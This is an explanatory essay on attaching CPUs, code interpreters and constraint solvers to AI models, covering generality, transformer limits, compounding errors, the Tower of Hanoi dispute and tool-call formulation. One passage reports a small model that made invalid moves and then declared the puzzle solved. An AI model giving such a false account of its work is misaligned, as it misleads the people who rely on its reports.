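# Attaching a CPU or other specialised module to an AGI, and what this means for generality

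## What it means to attach a module to a general system

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do, or learn to do, a very wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks its makers did not build it for. Researchers call this breadth generality, and they disagree about how much of it a system needs to count as AGI. A general system may still be better at some tasks than others. It may draft a sound contract and find the fault in a computer program, but make a mistake in a long multiplication that any laptop can do in a tiny fraction of a second.

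The common remedy is to connect the system to a module, a component that does one kind of work. Calculators, chess engines and constraint solvers (programs that look for values satisfying a list of conditions) are all modules. The standard example is the CPU (central processing unit), the part of an ordinary computer that carries out a program's instructions exactly and in order. Engineers call it offloading when a system gives part of a task to a module instead of working it out in the AI model itself.

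Attaching a specialised module to a general system raises two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether the system can take on the module and use it well. Connecting a module and counting the right answers can settle much of this practical question. The second is whether the combined system still counts as general, which also requires deciding what "general" means and which components to judge together. Someone could accept that a model with a CPU never gets a multiplication wrong and still deny that this shows anything about the model's generality.

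General also differs from universal, since a general system can learn many domains, while a universal one could do every task. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet ties generality to the range of tasks within human experience and rejects universality as a reasonable goal for AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a similar distinction when arguing against Yann LeCun, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*.

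### Two ways of computing

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, takes in text as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and adds up the results, and the network outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Training sets the weights, without anyone writing rules for subjects such as French grammar or contract law. It runs the network on enormous quantities of text and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly so that the probabilities fit the text better.

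Training a network on text produces a function that gives a plausible continuation for almost any input, including inputs unlike anything in the training text. Even when a request is vague or misspelled, the output is often useful. This tolerance is harmful in multiplication, because every digit of the answer has to be right and the network produces each one as a best guess. To multiply two 20-digit numbers by the school method, a model has to get 400 single-digit products right and then do a long addition with carries, so a small chance of error at each step becomes a large chance of a wrong answer.

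A CPU fetches an instruction from a list in memory, carries it out and goes on to the next, unless the instruction sends it elsewhere in the list. Each instruction is a small step, such as copying a number, adding two numbers or comparing them. Fixed circuits carry out each instruction, and the same inputs give the same output every time. Most current CPUs handle whole numbers of up to 64 binary digits at once. Most 20-digit numbers are longer than that, so to multiply two of them, a program splits each into two pieces, multiplies each piece of one by each piece of the other, and adds up the four results with their carries.

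A CPU can do more than arithmetic. With a different program, the same circuits can sort a list of names or play chess. Computer scientists call such a device a universal machine because it can run any program, given enough time and memory. This does not mean that a CPU can do every task, and someone or something still has to supply the program. For example, a CPU can't work out how much a town should set aside for repairing its bridges until the question has been turned into instructions, and it will carry out any mistakes in those instructions exactly.

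Chollet describes a scale that helps to place a module and a general system. At one end are static systems that consist of what their makers wrote into them, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. At the other are systems that start with very little and learn nearly everything from data, such as a densely connected neural network. In Chollet's sense, to generalise is to handle something that neither the system nor its maker could know in advance. He therefore says that a sorting program with a proof of correctness does not "generalise" to all lists of integers, since the proof already covers every list. By the same measure, a multiplication routine does not generalise, even though it is correct for every pair of whole numbers that fits in memory.

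Neural networks run on chips that multiply, and a large model needs billions of multiplications for each word of its output. These combine weights with inputs to produce the next word, and none of them is the multiplication in the user's question. The network cannot directly make the chip multiply two numbers that appear in the text, but attaching a CPU gives it a direct way to multiply them.

### A model that cannot multiply

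Suppose a language model answers questions about law, cooking and physics as well as a good graduate in each subject. On its own, it rarely multiplies two 20-digit numbers correctly, but it always does once its makers connect it to a CPU.

The core model, meaning the trained network without any attached component, communicates with the CPU through text. It writes a short passage in an agreed format, called a tool call. The surrounding software, called the harness, detects the tool call, runs the multiplication on the CPU and adds the product to the core model's input text. The core model then writes out the answer. None of its weights change in this example. If the model can write whole programs for the CPU to run, engineers call the module a code interpreter.

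Before the CPU can help, the core model has to turn the problem into the exact input that the module accepts. This step, the formulation, is trivial for the multiplication, where the model only has to copy forty digits and put an asterisk in the middle. For the town's bridges it is most of the work, because the model must choose a period, an interest rate and a list of bridges before there is any sum to do. The model can also fail to call the module, or garble the result on the way back. The practical question is largely how often these failures occur. In the example they never do, which leaves only the question of classification. The makers have turned a nearly certain failure into a certain success, but have they made the system more general?

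### Four system boundaries

What it means to attach a module to a general system depends on the system boundary, which sets the components we judge when we call a system general. The choice of boundary can change results substantially. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) defines a working agent as a pair, S = (M, H), where M is the model and H the harness, and measures the pair. It cites results on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent has to discover the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. The score depends on the levels the agent completes and on how few actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 in a simple harness and 100 in harnesses whose development people had guided. Which score describes Sol depends on where we draw the boundary.

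The narrowest boundary includes only the core model. Attaching a CPU changes nothing within it, because the example model still multiplies as badly as before without the harness. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) similarly prefer to test the separate abilities that underlie human thinking, and they distrust broad tasks that a system might complete by compensating for something it lacks. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength to cover a weakness and so looks more general than it is. Their examples are very long inputs in place of lasting memory, and external search in place of reliable recall. Calling the CPU a contortion extends the term to a new case.

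The failure may not count against the model in the first place. Hendrycks and colleagues take a well-educated adult as their standard, and very few adults could multiply two 20-digit numbers in their heads, though most could do it slowly with pencil and paper. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) similarly objects to testing tool-using models without their tools, which he likens to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. He argues that most of what makes humans cognitively distinctive came from accumulating tools such as writing and mathematics, long after the brain had stopped changing substantially. The comparison is imperfect, though, because learning to write changes the person, whereas adding the CPU left all of the example model's weights unchanged.

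A wider boundary includes the model and the tools its makers supply. The system within this boundary multiplies correctly, and for Krakauer a model with a calculator, a code interpreter and a web browser is not the same cognitive system as the model alone. Sources differ on whether tools belong inside the boundary. The survey *Generative to Agentic AI* (2025) concedes that tool use could count as interaction with an environment, but treats tools as integral components of the system, partly because using one often takes a single call rather than a long cycle of perceiving and acting. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) puts tools in the system's environment, while noting that they affect what the system can do. The choice of boundary is a convention, and a claim that a system is general means little until one knows which boundary it assumes.

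The example system gained a skill inside this boundary. Chollet warns that building more prior knowledge into a system can raise its performance on a task without changing its ability to generalise, and a bare multiplier fits that description well. A CPU that can run any program fits it less well, because it adds a whole class of possible skills, but only if the model can write the programs.

Specialised parts do not by themselves rule out generality. The online essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, which calls itself "exploratory and unconfident", points to the human brain, where damage to one region can destroy the ability to tell faces apart while leaving object recognition largely intact. It speculates that people become good at new tasks by growing specialised circuits for them. A commenter on the essay distinguishes minds with a fixed set of special-purpose processes from minds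 that can generate new ones as needed. On this view, humans are partly both, and the more they can generate new processes, the more they qualify as general.

That thought suggests a boundary around the model and the tools it makes. Suppose the makers supply a code interpreter but no multiplication routine, and the model writes the routine. The CPU does the same arithmetic as before, but the method now comes from the model's output, and the model might also write a tool for a problem that nobody foresaw. One still has to check how much of the tool the model made. In Python, a common programming language, an asterisk already multiplies whole numbers of any practical length, so a model that types one has used a tool that other people built. A program that split the numbers into parts, multiplied them and carried would be stronger evidence that the model made the tool. The models that Lehmann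 and Vahdati studied went much further and built complete harnesses for the ARC-AGI-3 games without human edits, with results ranging from zero to nearly the maximum. Even so, they worked inside a ready-made coding program, with Python and scientific libraries that people had installed.

The widest boundary includes the whole product, along with its designers' work. In the example, a designer noticed that the model multiplied badly, decided that a CPU would fix this, and wrote the harness. Lehmann and Vahdati argue that if an engineer has to do this for every new kind of task, it is the engineer's understanding that improves, and the engineer passes it to the system by hand. Chollet makes the harsher claim that a program that merely encodes an engineer's solution is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

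This boundary includes so much human intelligence that it makes the system look better on performance, but it can make it look less general. Chollet's distinction between two kinds of generalisation explains why. System-centric generalisation is the ability to handle situations that are new to the system. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that are new to both the system and its developers, which amounts to treating the developers as part of the system. Long multiplication isn't new to any developer, so even perfect multiplication doesn't count as developer-aware generalisation.

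The differences between the boundaries become clearer when another weakness appears. Suppose the example model is also poor at scheduling nurses so that nobody works two nights in a row. The core model alone stays poor at this, and so does a model with a fixed multiplier until someone attaches a constraint solver. A model that makes its own tools may write a solver during the task. The whole product will probably have a solver after the next release, which is a kind of adaptability, although the engineers would be doing the adapting.

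## What a neural network cannot compute reliably on its own

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes all the words of its input at the same time. This design lets companies train models quickly on thousands of chips, but it limits how many steps a model can compute in sequence before it produces the next word. A model can overcome much of that limit by writing out intermediate results, but each step still carries a small chance of a mistake.

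### One pass through a transformer

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer updates a token's numbers using what the layer below computed for that token and the ones before it. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, therefore allows only as many updates in sequence as there are layers. A longer input gives each layer more to compute in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

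Suppose someone puts five cups in a row, reads out a list of rearrangements and asks for the final order. The obvious method is to work out the order after each rearrangement, which takes 100 steps for a list of 100. A network with 30 layers can't do 100 steps one after another in a single pass. It could instead combine the rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only seven rounds for a list of 100. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list, and the network has a fixed number of layers.

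Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a formal version of this limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They compare a forward pass to a circuit, a network of simple gates without loops. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length and the longest path through the circuit stays below a fixed length for inputs of every size. They proved that every problem a transformer can solve exactly in one pass lies in TC⁰, assuming that the number of binary digits in each number inside the network grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical network uses.

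TC⁰ probably leaves out many problems that a laptop solves easily, such as solving a system of linear equations or finding a contradiction in a long list of if–then rules. Nobody has proved this, but most complexity theorists believe it. The theorem is also about inputs of unlimited length, so a transformer may still solve such problems when the input is short, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out.

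The theorem doesn't explain why the example model fails at multiplication, because circuits in TC⁰ can multiply. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023), which tested language models on multiplication and two kinds of puzzle, notes that all its tasks belong to a class that transformers can express. But training still has to find weights that carry out the multiplication, and the model still has to get every digit right.

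### What written steps add

A model can do more work in sequence if it writes intermediate results, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a chain of 1,000 tokens gives it 1,000 passes in a row. With the cups, the model can write down the order after each rearrangement, so it only has to apply one at a time. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains before answering.

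How much this adds depends on the length of the chain, as Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). If the number of written steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, transformers gain little. If it grows in proportion to the input's length, they can follow any process that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads, such as tracking the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, they can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps limited in the same way. Sorting, multiplication and solving linear equations are all in P.

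The proof shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing out one step for each step the machine takes. It assumes an idealised form of attention, the operation by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, and a slight change to the usual design. It shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model so many times would probably be impractical.

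*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the cup problem on small transformers, most with four layers, trained on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements of five objects. The lists used only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, so a guess is right one time in 60. Models that wrote down each intermediate order solved lists of every length. When the researchers erased these steps just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models that had never learned to write the steps solved only short lists, though extra layers let them solve somewhat longer ones.

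He and his colleagues also erased the chains of larger, openly available reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences didn't lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain. A finished chain often states the answer somewhere, and then the last pass only has to find it, so these results don't show that every sentence in the chain mattered.

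### How small errors add up

If a calculation has n steps and each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the probabilities multiply, so all n steps are right with probability pⁿ.

If the example model gets each of the 400 digit products in its 20-digit multiplication right 99.9% of the time, it gets all of them right about 67% of the time. At 99% per product, that falls to about 2%. The additions involve roughly as many digit operations as the products, so including them at the same error rate would lower the 67% to about 45%. To have a 99% chance of getting just the 400 products right, the model would need an error rate of at most about one in 40,000.

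*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how many steps a task can have before the chance of success drops to a given level s. This number is the logarithm of s divided by the logarithm of p. For a 50% chance of success, it is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Improving accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% therefore makes the feasible calculation ten times longer, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps.

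The formula assumes that steps are independent and that no mistake gets corrected. The second assumption fails when a model checks its work and corrects mistakes. If it gets 1% of the digit products wrong but corrects nine out of ten of those mistakes, the remaining error rate is 0.1%, and the chance of getting all 400 right rises from 2% to 67%.

Checking helps even more if the model can repair a mistake at any later step. Dziri and colleagues derive a formula for a task that applies the same operation repeatedly. Let ε be the chance that a correct result goes wrong at the next step, and c the chance that a wrong result becomes right again. If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁). Over a long task, this settles at c/(c + ε). If c is zero, it falls to zero, as in the simple formula. If ε is 1% and c is 9%, it settles at 90%. Dziri and colleagues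 draw a pessimistic conclusion because they take c to be the chance of returning to the right result by accident, which is tiny. Deliberate checking could make c much larger, although a model that checks badly may also change steps that were right.

### Multiplication in 2023

The experiments of Dziri and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how a model can produce parts of a product without carrying out the multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave the correct product of two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy fell close to zero as the numbers grew towards five digits.

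The researchers then trained an older model, GPT-3, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on, but did badly on larger ones. The same thing happened when they also trained it on the written working. They then tried training for much longer, since networks sometimes discover a general rule long after they have memorised the examples. That run cost $50,000, and the model did no better on larger problems.

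The models often got the first and last digits of a product right even when the whole answer was wrong. These digits are easy to guess because they depend mostly on the first and last digits of the two numbers. In one test with four-digit and two-digit numbers, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working, so the models had evidently not derived those answers from the steps they wrote down. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models mostly matched fragments of calculations from their training data. That is a reasonable reading, but the models came before today's reasoning models, so the results are weak evidence of what later training can achieve.

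### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. For n disks, the simple method is to move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target peg, and then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and over a million for twenty.

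*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) used this and three other puzzles to test reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models solved small towers but began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with a few more disks they never succeeded. On the hardest puzzles they also wrote shorter chains of thought, despite having plenty of room left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

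*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model run without a chain of thought, had to solve the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 127 moves. Its first 22 moves were correct. The 23rd put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. After dozens more invalid moves, the output ended at move 63 with a statement that all the disks had arrived.

Critics replied that the Apple test measured something other than reasoning. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, made the case in three parts:

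- A list of moves needs about ten tokens per move, so a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens runs out of room at 12 or 13 disks. Some models stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer short.
- Another of the puzzles, River Crossing, has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, yet the Apple researchers counted these cases as failures.
- When Lawsen asked models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, accuracy was very high.

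The objection about River Crossing was correct, and in a revised version of their paper Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with six or more pairs, along with towers of more than 12 disks. But the output limit can't explain the failures on smaller towers. A solution for eight disks needs only about 2,500 tokens, and the models typically made their first illegal move around move 40. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limits he calculated, and suggests that models misjudge how much room they have for output. That could explain answers that stop early, but not illegal moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle in stages, so that no single reply had to be long. The model still failed on larger towers.

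Lawsen's request for a program is the closest this dispute comes to a rerun with tools. The models had to write only the method, in under 5,000 tokens, and a CPU could generate the 32,767 moves. He ran too few trials to give a precise success rate, but the result shows that models can give a correct method for producing a solution they fail to write out. It is weaker evidence that they can work out a method themselves, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and online.

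Shojaee and colleagues say they excluded tools from this test because they wanted to study reasoning rather than get the right answer. They compare it to a mathematics exam that asks students to integrate by hand, although software could do it instantly. This is a fair reason to test models without tools, but the result then applies only to the core model.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

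In most puzzles, a model has to find a plan and then carry it out, so a wrong answer could come from a failure at either step. Sinha and colleagues removed the need for a plan. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total.

Without a chain of thought, most models got the first step right almost every time, but their accuracy soon fell. Even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns more than half the time. Larger models completed more turns before making an error, although the task needed no knowledge beyond the dictionary.

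The models also got worse at individual steps as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Since training favours likely continuations, a text full of wrong sums may make another wrong sum more likely. The effect also appeared in larger models, but not in Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought. One possible reason is that the software removed the chains from earlier turns, so the model started each turn without its earlier reasoning.

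Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without a chain of thought, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. At that rate, a model would get all 400 digit products of the example right about 96% of the time, though adding from a dictionary and multiplying digits are different tasks. These 2025 figures show how quickly execution can improve, but newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so they don't show how reliable execution is in late 2026.

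### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) used gpt-4.1-mini, a cheap non-reasoning model, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. The model got roughly one in 1,000 single moves wrong, so on its own it would have practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row.

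Each request was for a single move. It contained the solution method, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new positions. Ordinary software then copied those positions into the next request, so the model never received a long history that might contain its own mistakes.

They also put every move to a vote. The software asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out replies that were very long or in the wrong format, since these were more often wrong. Suppose the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong answer. The odds in its favour are p/(1 − p) for one vote, and that number raised to the power k for a lead of k votes. The chance that the vote picks the right move is then

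1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

At 99% accuracy and a lead of three votes, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 moves, so the chance of finishing the million-move puzzle without an error is 34%. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance rises to 99.9%. If the example model's mistakes were independent, the same vote would raise its chance of getting all 400 of its digit products right from 2% to more than 99.9%.

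Voting fails if the model keeps making the same mistake at the same step. Meyerson and colleagues checked for this by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and found no move that it got wrong both times. During the full run, one move still took 18 rounds of voting. Their choice to vote on single moves also matters. When Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote among complete answers to a long sum, the length that models could handle rose only slightly.

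The million-move result shows that an unreliable model can carry out a very long task with enough help from its harness. People supplied the method and divided the task into moves, and software tracked the disks and counted the votes. The result is therefore weak evidence of how long the core model can keep going by itself. A CPU running a short program could produce the same moves in about a second. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle, and say they chose it to study how language models handle many steps.

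### Execution, planning or the test

Part of the 2025 dispute was about mistakes in the test. Some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible, and some puzzles required more moves than a model's output had room for. Neither problem affects the failures on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

Those failures seem to be mostly errors of execution. The models could write a correct program for the puzzle, and giving them the method made no difference, as we would expect if they already knew it. Sinha and colleagues argue that execution is the problem, and their running-sum tasks show that it can fail even when there is nothing to plan.

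Random slips at a constant rate don't fully explain these failures, however. If each move had the same chance of going wrong, the first mistake would tend to come at about the same move with 10 disks as with 12. Yet Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with 10 disks, but before move 50 with 12. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 with no randomness in its choice of words, and it still collapsed at eight disks. A larger puzzle seems to change how a model approaches it, perhaps by leading it to take shortcuts.

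The River Crossing puzzle is the best evidence for a problem with planning. Three pairs of people can cross in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually broke a rule after about four, although it could complete the 31 moves of a five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly. An 11-move solution is too short for small slips to explain this failure. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few examples of the puzzle, in which case the model had to search for a solution instead of recalling one. The six people and the boat can be arranged on the two banks in only 128 ways, so a CPU could search them all in an instant, but the model would first have to turn the rules into a correct program.

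## How a system hands a subtask to an outside module

Before a CPU can search for a river crossing or multiply two numbers, the core model has to pass it the job. This takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the answer wrong even if the module works correctly.

### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a hospital ward manager asks an AI system for a night rota for four nurses, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev. One nurse works each night. Nobody works two nights in a row or more than two nights a week, and the same rota repeats every week.

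The system has a calculator, a web search and a constraint solver. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) describes the typical setup, in which the harness lists the available tools in the model's input, with the information each one needs. The next token the core model writes can begin either an ordinary reply or a tool call, so there is usually no separate program that decides whether to use a tool.

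The model first has to recognise that assigning nurses to seven nights under several rules is a job for a module, and that the solver is the right one. It could probably fill in the rota unaided for four nurses, but it would be much more likely to break a rule with 40 nurses and a month of shifts.

Next comes the formulation. The solver can't read the manager's message, so the model has to express the rota in numbers. Let x(n, d) be 1 if nurse n works on night d and 0 if not, with Monday as night 1 and Sunday as night 7. Four nurses and seven nights give 28 of these numbers, and the solver has to find values for all of them that satisfy four constraints:

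- For each night d, x(Ana, d) + x(Ben, d) + x(Chloe, d) + x(Dev, d) = 1, so exactly one nurse works.
- For each nurse n and each night d from 1 to 6, x(n, d) + x(n, d + 1) ≤ 1, so nobody works two nights in a row within the week.
- For each nurse n, x(n, 7) + x(n, 1) ≤ 1, so nobody works a Sunday and the Monday after it.
- For each nurse n, x(n, 1) + x(n, 2) + … + x(n, 7) ≤ 2, so nobody works more than two nights a week.

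Real rotas need more than this. *Automated Conversion of Static to Dynamic Scheduler via Natural Language* (2024) includes a nurse-scheduling program for CP-SAT, a free solver from Google. The program's inputs include each nurse's availability and rest days, the staff needed for the morning, afternoon and night shifts, and limits on working hours. If the manager leaves out something the solver needs, such as the number of nurses per night, the model should prompt the manager for it instead of making up a value.

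The harness then runs the call. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works with a code interpreter. The model writes a program between two markers. When the closing marker appears, the harness pauses the model and runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do little damage. The harness adds the output, or the error message if the program crashed, to the model's input, and the model continues writing. It may write more programs before answering.

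For the rota, the output is a list of the x values that equal 1. The model has to turn these back into names and days, and it should compare the result with the manager's message before replying. Checking a rota is much easier than finding one, since the model only has to go through seven names and look for a broken rule.

### A valid rota that breaks the manager's rule

The model could easily leave out the constraint about Sunday and Monday, because a rule about consecutive nights looks complete once it covers every pair of neighbouring nights from Monday to Sunday. The table shows a rota the solver could return with all four constraints, and one it could return without the constraint about Sunday and Monday.

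| Constraints | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
| Sunday–Monday missing | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Ben | Chloe | Ana |

The lower rota satisfies every constraint that the solver received. The problem appears only when the week repeats and Ana works Sunday night and then Monday night. The missing constraint may also go unnoticed for a while. Without it, 984 rotas are possible, and only 144 of them give one nurse both nights. If the solver were equally likely to return any of the 984, about six tests in seven would produce a correct rota from a faulty formulation.

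*SemOPT* (2026) calls this a semantic error because the program runs and returns an answer, but to a different problem. It calls an error syntactic if running the program exposes it, either because the program crashes or because the solver finds the constraints impossible to satisfy. For example, if the model limited each nurse to one night a week, four nurses could not cover seven nights, and the solver would report that no rota exists.

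Many systems repair a formulation by returning the solver's error message to the model. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) points out that this doesn't help when the formulation omits a constraint, because the solver reports no error. When the constraints cannot all be met, the paper's method finds a smallest conflicting set and gives it to the model. With the one-night limit, that set would be the limits for all four nurses and the cover requirements for any five nights, which points fairly directly to the mistake.

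Models often seem to misread the problem. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) traced the main failure in the solver programs it audited to how models read the written problem, not to the solver's reasoning. *When Words Change the Model* (2025) found that adding the single word "maximise" to a description could make a model write an optimisation problem when the task only asked for a solution that met the constraints.

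Stronger models make these mistakes too, though the mix varies. *FrontierOR* (2026) tests models on large optimisation problems. Claude Opus 4.6 most often specified constraints wrongly (39.1% of its errors), while Claude Fable 5 most often made programming mistakes (32.0% of its errors). These shares don't show how often either model failed.

A separate program can check the solver's answer against the original request. For the rota, it could write out two weeks in a row and look for any nurse who works consecutive nights. But if the same model writes the checker, it may again omit the comparison between Sunday night and the following Monday night.

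### How reliable the whole chain is

The chance that a call ends in a correct answer is the product of the chances that each step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. Suppose that the model delegates the rota to the solver with probability 0.98, formulates it correctly with probability 0.90 and reads the answer back correctly with probability 0.99. If the solver never fails, the total is

0.98 × 0.90 × 1.00 × 0.99 ≈ 0.87.

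These values are only illustrative, but they show why a perfect module still leaves the core model's errors in place. The system produces a wrong rota about 13% of the time, and improving the solver can't reduce that. Perfect delegation and reading would raise the overall success rate only to 0.90, while improving the formulation step from 0.90 to 0.99 would raise it to 0.96.

The product slightly understates the system's chances, because a model that doesn't call the solver may still find a good rota. It also leaves out the check. If checking caught half of the formulation errors and the model then corrected them, the chance of a correct formulation would rise to 0.95 and the total to 0.92. In a longer job, the chances for each call multiply, as they did for the digit products. Ten calls in a row at 0.87 each would all succeed only about 26% of the time, assuming independent mistakes and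 no corrections.

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a calculator and tested them on GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems whose small numbers had been replaced with large ones. In an extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, called the calculator on 97% of the problems and got 2% of them right. When the researchers allowed calls on only 20% of the problems, its score rose to 14%. The calculator presumably worked every time, but the model often failed to use it properly.

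### When a call is worth making

A call takes time and computing power, and sometimes incurs a fee. It can also lead the model to make a mistake it wouldn't have made unaided. The system should therefore call a module only if the gain in expected value justifies the extra time, computing power and any fee.

Let p₀ be the chance of a right answer without the module and p₁ the chance with it, including any errors in formulation and reading. If a right answer is worth V and the call adds a cost C, the rule is to call when

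V × (p₁ − p₀) > C.

If a right answer is worth 10 cents and a call to the module costs a tenth of a cent, the call is worth making only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than one percentage point.

A model should do a calculation like 30 × 40 / 2 itself rather than call an outside module. In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) give this as an example of an unnecessary call, which their model made to confirm the result. If the model gets such calculations right 99.9% of the time, a call can raise its accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. That gain is worth a hundredth of a cent, a tenth of what the call costs.

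The CPU is the better choice for the 20-digit multiplication. At 99% accuracy per digit product, the model alone has only about a 2% chance of getting the right answer. If calling the CPU raises that chance to 99%, the gain is worth 9.7 cents.

Whether the call is worth making also depends on what the answer is for. If 30 × 40 / 2 were part of a drug dose calculation and a right answer were worth $1,000, the same 0.1-percentage-point gain in accuracy would be worth $1, well above the cost of the call.

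Wu and colleagues split the decision to call a tool into need, utility and affordability. Need is whether the model falls short on its own, utility is how much the tool changes the result, and affordability is whether that change justifies the resources used. Utility can't exceed the room for improvement, so a model that is nearly always right has almost nothing to gain. Utility can also be negative, for example when a search returns misleading pages. If a system can make only a fixed number of calls, it should use them on the questions with the largest gains.

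This is difficult in practice because the model has to decide using estimates of both probabilities, which it can base only on the question and its training on similar questions.

### How models learn to call

Early systems differed in how much of the decision they left to the language model. MRKL, which AI21 Labs proposed in 2022, used a router to send each request to a suitable module, such as a calculator or a database. PAL, from later that year, put worked examples in the prompt so that the model would write its reasoning as a Python program, which an interpreter then ran to compute the answer.

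Toolformer, from Meta in 2023, trained a model to decide when to call a tool. The model inserted possible calls into ordinary text, and software ran them. The researchers kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict, then trained the model on the text containing those calls.

Researchers also trained models on solutions in which a stronger model had used tools. Feng and colleagues argue that such training mostly teaches a model to imitate the examples, so it may not learn when calling a tool would help on unfamiliar problems. In reinforcement learning, the model instead attempts a problem several times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely.

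Feng and colleagues started with written solutions to mathematics problems. They replaced calculations done by hand with short programs and their outputs, and removed any solution that no longer reached the right answer. They trained an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on these examples, then switched to reinforcement learning with a code interpreter. A right final answer scored 1 and anything else scored −1, whether or not the model had used code. They left the interpreter's output out of the training target, so the model learned to write programs and use their results without learning to predict the output.

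They tested the model on AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and averaged the results over 32 runs. On the 2024 problems, the original model scored 26.7%. Training on the examples alone raised this to 40.9%, and reinforcement learning with the interpreter raised it to 67.0% after 400 steps. Reinforcement learning without the interpreter reached 40.0% after 1,080 steps. The gap was smaller on the 2025 problems, where the model scored 49.3% with the interpreter and 36.7% without it.

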